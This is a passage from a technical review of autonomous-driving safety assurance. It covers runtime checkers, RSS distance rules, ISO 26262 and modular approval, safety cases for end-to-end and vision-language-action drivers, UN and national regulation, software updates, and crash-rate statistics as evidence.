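| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Plus rule-based check of each path | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Plus independent detection of obstacles | 74.0% | 0.050 |
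| Plus recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with the simulator's true scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule check alone prevented most collisions, but the car then often failed to reach its destination. Adding independent detection reduced collisions and helped more cars arrive, because it found missed obstacles and removed some false ones. In the recovery step, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre, such as reversing or driving around the obstacle, and the checker tests it. This got more cars to their destination but caused nearly three times as many collisions as stopping. The model also takes seconds to decide, which is slow for driving in traffic.

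The car had about 11 collisions per 100 routes even when it was given the true scene from the simulator. Perfect perception doesn't make the check a guarantee of safety, because the check only compares each path's score with a threshold and doesn't prove that the car can always stop.

A distance rule did worse in *AutoAgent0*'s comparison of methods on 160 of the routes. Braking according to RSS lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, although the driving score, which also gives credit for partial progress, rose from 66.7 to 69.5. The car braked only if a separate planning score also favoured braking, so this wasn't a test of RSS alone. A checker may also have little to correct. When *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) added a clearance check to a rule-based planner, the overall collision figures didn't change.

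*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that good results with a checker can hide a bad planner. The backup that always stopped Motional's car for the cyclist is an example. To know how often they rely on the checker, developers have to count its interventions as well as crashes.

### Harms that a distance rule leaves out

Stopping isn't always safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists rear-end collisions among the risks of braking too often. Under RSS, a driver who follows at 25 m instead of 40 m is to blame for the crash, but assigning blame doesn't protect the people in either car. In one scene from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the guard found no permitted way forward, and the car stopped. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road another car might be coming.

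*ScenePilot* (2026) notes that a car with too little room to stop may still have room to move sideways. In that case, a safety controller that can only brake will hit the obstacle. One that can also steer could avoid it, but needs to know what is in the next lane.

Besides following distance, RSS has rules for reckless cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility, such as a row of parked cars that may hide a child. These other rules require more information than a gap and two speeds, including who has priority and what the sensors can't see. Other harms don't involve an unsafe gap, such as when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who was already underneath it, so the distance to the next obstacle couldn't be used to decide whether the car should move.

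## Approving modules separately and approving the whole vehicle

Carmakers have long bought brakes, sensors and control units from suppliers, so car safety standards already contain an informal version of assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers, rather than model checkers, confirm that the assumptions hold. End-to-end networks fit this practice badly, and much of the safety evidence is starting to come from tests of the whole vehicle, audits of the development process and monitoring on the road.

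### Parts built for an unknown car

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", such as a braking unit for cars not yet designed. Because the supplier can't derive safety requirements from a particular vehicle, it assumes some requirements and conditions of use, writes them down and develops the part to match. The carmaker must confirm that these assumptions hold in its vehicle. If one doesn't, either the part or the vehicle has to change.

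In contract terms, the supplier shows that the part implements (A, G), and the carmaker shows that the vehicle satisfies A. Suppose the brakes in the earlier example guarantee 6 m/s² in vehicles of up to 2,000 kg, and a carmaker fits them to a van that weighs 2,400 kg. The same braking force slows the van at only 5 m/s², so from 20 m/s it needs 50 m to stop instead of 43.3 m. The brakes still meet their contract, but the carmaker has overlooked its assumption about the vehicle's weight.

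ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a safety requirement between two elements. It grades requirements from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Two elements developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement if each would satisfy the requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to check whether a single cause could disable both or a fault in one could spread to the other. They may also develop one element to ordinary quality standards if the other meets level D. This arrangement suits a learned planner paired with a conventional checker, but the two would fail the independence test if they relied on the same encoder.

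The standard covers only malfunctions. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough. A network that runs exactly as trained but misses a pedestrian falls under ISO 21448.

### Approving driving software module by module

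Klamann and Winner, of TU Darmstadt in Germany, want to approve driving software module by module, without testing the whole vehicle. Manufacturers could then reuse an approved module in another vehicle model, or change one module and keep the approvals of the rest.

The main danger is that a module's developers know too little about the other modules. They may not know how those modules behave or what their own output does to the vehicle, so they omit a requirement or a test and approve a module that is unsafe. Klamann and Winner therefore extend the usual description of an interface, which covers syntax and semantics, with influencing factors and impacts. For the gap to an obstacle, the four parts might look like this (the entries are invented), with a latent vector for comparison:

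| Part | Gap in an object list | Latent vector |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | One number in metres, ten times a second | 256 numbers, ten times a second |
| Semantics | Distance from the front bumper to the nearest point of the obstacle | Whatever the planner has learned to use |
| Influencing factors | Low sun, rain, delay in the image buffer | The same, but with unknown effects on each number |
| Impacts | Too high: late braking. Too low: needless braking | Unknown until the planner runs |

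The influencing factors are easy to leave out of an ordinary contract. In the Uber software that failed in Tempe, a change in an object's class affected the forecast of its path. An engineer required to list everything that influences a forecast might have noticed this, though the requirement can't guarantee it.

Klamann (2024), in *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge*, makes the interface description, now called S2I2, part of a larger argument. Klamann argues that engineers can specify a module as well as they can specify a whole system, and that the module's tests are complete and valid. Both claims leave some uncertainty, because information can get lost when engineers break vehicle requirements down into module requirements, so Klamann adds a third strand, a search for mistakes in that step.

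Klamann uses the modular vehicle from UNICARagil, a German research project, to show how S2I2 avoids faults and misunderstandings before the modules are assembled. This is useful evidence that the description helps, but it comes from a single project. Giving up whole-vehicle tests would require the much stronger claim that the descriptions omit no important dependency. The uncertainty about interfaces that Schubert and colleagues reported arose in a later project with the same prototypes.

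Experts can always forget an influencing factor. *Towards a Data-Based Interface Definition to Support a Modular Safety Approval* (2024), also from Darmstadt, argues that it is hard to show completeness with methods based on expert knowledge, and proposes defining interfaces partly from data. The approach is inspired by design by contract, and the researchers tried it in simulation on a modular vehicle with a reduced operational design domain.

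Data can contain combinations of values that no engineer thought of. But like the recorded ranges for the Audi network, the data cover only scenes that have occurred, and engineers can add missing cases by hand only for quantities they can interpret.

### Safety cases for learned drivers

A single network that does all the driving has no internal interfaces to describe. Developers can still write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

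Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from Wayve, apply the Assurance 2.0 method to Wayve's AV2.0, which they describe as a single neural network. The method adds "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong, to the usual claims, arguments and evidence. Developers must either answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk.

The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace it with the more tangible claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument in three steps:

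1. By phase: requirements, testing, and the period after deployment.
2. By stage within each phase, such as planning the tests or handling incidents. There are 15 stages in all.
3. By what each stage depends on: people, tools, methods, materials (such as datasets and documents) and the organisation around them.

Each of the resulting 75 claims needs a second claim that someone has measured the quality of its evidence, so a complete case has at least 150 claims. None of them corresponds to perception, prediction or planning. In Chen and colleagues' worked examples, the evidence includes reviewed lists of requirements, a quality score for the training data, the CVs of the test staff, and procedures for monitoring cars in service.

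Such evidence can expose an unqualified test team or a dataset without night driving. But a well-run team can still train a network that overestimates gaps. To rule that out, testers have to show that the vehicle meets its requirements, which for a single network means testing the whole driver. The argument also depends heavily on the side claim, because it can miss a hazard that nobody wrote a requirement for.

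*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety argument by manoeuvre. It covers nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. Its example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera and can take instructions in words. The paper provides two patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when a pedestrian is behind it, and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

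They find the dangerous instructions with the hazard analysis common in the car industry, which involves working out what happens in each situation if a function fails. It covers only hazards, so they add "safe events" that describe the correct outcome of a harmless instruction. Without these, a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the hazard requirements.

The division resembles Bozga and Sifakis's rules for following, merging and crossing, but there is no proof that its pieces cover everything. A car can change lanes while it slows down at an intersection, and the safety case needs evidence for such combinations too. Whether an instruction is dangerous also depends on the scene, so someone has to label the instruction for each scene.

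One goal in the SimLingo case is that the system processes camera information properly. Although this resembles a module-level claim, testers couldn't check it separately because SimLingo's perception isn't a separate module. They would have to judge it from the driving or from the model's written commentary, and in tests of other models such text had little influence on the path. Yu and colleagues state that the case applies to the simulator, where other road users behave randomly. Their paper sets out the structure of an argument and doesn't measure how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction.

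### What standards and regulators require

Four documents matter most for automated driving, besides ISO 26262 and ISO 21448:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What the evidence must cover |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Any part that uses AI, or the whole driving system if it is one network |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Published in 2025 | The automated driving system, from design to use on the road |
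| UL 4600 | First published in 2020 | The whole autonomous product, through a safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force | The entire driving task |

The first two are specifications, which rank below full ISO standards. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to requiring evidence for modules. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already analysed the whole vehicle and set requirements for it. They must then trace those requirements to the AI, but the specification gives no specific method. An engineer still has to work out how a detector's error rate affects the risk of a crash.

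Its definition of an AI system includes both a complete vehicle system and an element of one. The same requirements therefore apply to a separate perception network, where the evidence is about perception, and to a single network trained to drive, where the evidence is about the whole driver. According to Chen and colleagues, ISO/TS 5083 also treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own validation. A component can be as large as the developer makes it, though. UL 4600, an American standard, doesn't prescribe an architecture either. None of the four appears to require a company that has trained perception, prediction and planning as one network to provide separate evidence for each.

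The UN rules are the most recent. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, prove that their test environments are credible, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the safety case must cover the entire driving task, with virtual, track and road tests. A Japanese official explained at a meeting summarised by GlobalAutoRegs that the rules rely more on these requirements than on fixed tests with pass marks.

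Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts, the UN Regulation and a global technical regulation under a separate treaty. The United States belongs to the second treaty, whose members each decide how much to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote. However, the United Nations treaty notice (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of those countries object. China has its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

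Officials are already discussing changes. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, discusses approving a driving system as a "separate technical unit", independently of the car. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating every assessment. The paper warns that the requirements may be hard to split between supplier and carmaker, that one may withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility may be unclear. It therefore suggests keeping some validation in the vehicle.

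Such a unit would be a safety element out of context that performs the entire driving task. An end-to-end network could qualify because the contract would apply only to its external interfaces. The contract's assumptions would cover the position of the cameras, the strength of the brakes and the size of the vehicle, all of which a carmaker can measure.

Japan's paper lists three problems with end-to-end systems: their transparency is limited, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. It proposes examining whether these systems need their own requirements. The working group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

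Nolte and colleagues caution against blaming AI for all of this. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked cars. If the requirements don't cover hidden areas, a conventional program and a neural network can both meet every requirement and still hit the pedestrian. They add that engineers find it hard to turn a safety measure for the whole vehicle into pass criteria for its parts, however they build the system. With a modular stack, engineers can test the parts separately, but they still have to decide how good each part must be.

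### After a software update

If a manufacturer updates its detector and the new contract refines the old one, engineers retest the detector and keep the existing arguments for planning and control. ISO/TS 5083 calls for assessing the impact of each change, then running new tests and updating the safety case. A contract limits how much of the system that assessment has to cover.

If the manufacturer instead retrains a single network to judge gaps better, the car may also merge or turn differently. No interface inside the network limits the effect, so developers have to repeat the tests for the entire driving task.

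Much of this work can be automated. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla runs a new network silently in customers' cars. More than 200 triggers detect likely errors, which Tesla uses to extend the training data and the tests before it retrains the network. But a silent network never steers, so it meets only the situations that the current driver gets into. If the new network would drift towards the kerb, the test can't show whether it would then recover. The paper also notes that moving from silent testing to real driving needs a safety argument, and that Tesla had given no further information about it.

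Updating a modular stack can be hard too. If the new detector also reports open car doors, the interface changes and planning must be checked again. A new planner can also invalidate the error rate measured for perception. An EU regulation published on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates because an update may affect other approved systems in the vehicle.

Existing UN rules divide approved software by function, so emergency braking and automated lane keeping, for example, have separate software identification numbers. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs is meant to avoid duplicate tests when updates require new approvals. If one network performs both emergency braking and lane keeping, retraining it changes the software behind both numbers.

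The Netherlands suggested a different approach in another of the October papers. Authorities would assess how a manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and model changes, and wouldn't have to re-approve each model update. Manufacturers could then fix a dangerous fault quickly, but authorities would have to rely on the manufacturers' own tests to catch a bad version before release.

### Crash rates as evidence

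Counting crashes is the alternative to all these arguments. A crash rate measures harm directly and includes the effects of unwritten assumptions. It also works the same way for a modular stack and a single network. Waymo uses both kinds of evidence, according to the 2024 paper by Ullrich and colleagues. Before deployment, the company treats its safety figures as predictions based on simulations and test drives. It then compares the cars' performance after deployment with human benchmarks.

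Crash counts from a driverless fleet can be very strong evidence about fairly common crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers on the same streets would have 100 injury crashes over 50 million miles, and the fleet has 20. Allowing for chance, the fleet's true average over that distance probably lies between 12 and 31, so it is much safer than the human drivers in this respect. No proof about planning or perception can show this so directly. The comparison must use similar roads, weather and hours, and count crashes the same way for both groups.

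Deaths are much rarer, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. In August 2026 Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. Human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths on average over 200 million miles, but about 9% of the time they would cause none by chance. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would therefore not quite have shown that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers at 95% confidence. An average can also hide a serious weakness, such as a failure to recognise people in wheelchairs, if the fleet seldom meets them.

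New software versions make the problem worse. Suppose the invented fleet drives 10 million miles a month, has four injury crashes a month on average, and receives an update that doubles this to eight. In a given month, the new version would have four or fewer crashes about 10% of the time, and the old version would have eight or more about 5% of the time. One month of data may therefore not be enough to detect the doubling, and by then the next version may be on the road.

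To count test miles driven by earlier versions of the software, developers have to argue that the changes since then didn't matter. Contracts can support that argument for the unchanged parts of a modular stack, but not for a single network that has been retrained.

Near misses provide evidence sooner than crashes because they are more frequent. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If one picks a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision does so about 83% of the time. But the dataset records human drivers, and a learned driver may fail differently. For example, the distance to the vehicle ahead gives no warning when a car fails to detect a pedestrian on an otherwise empty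 road.

Developers would therefore like to monitor missed detections directly. Schubert and colleagues point out that a car can't do this while driving, since it would have to know about the pedestrian it missed. They suggest monitoring substitutes, such as disagreement between several perception networks, or conditions known to affect perception, including weather, time of day and the car's speed. But the networks won't disagree if they all miss the same pedestrian.
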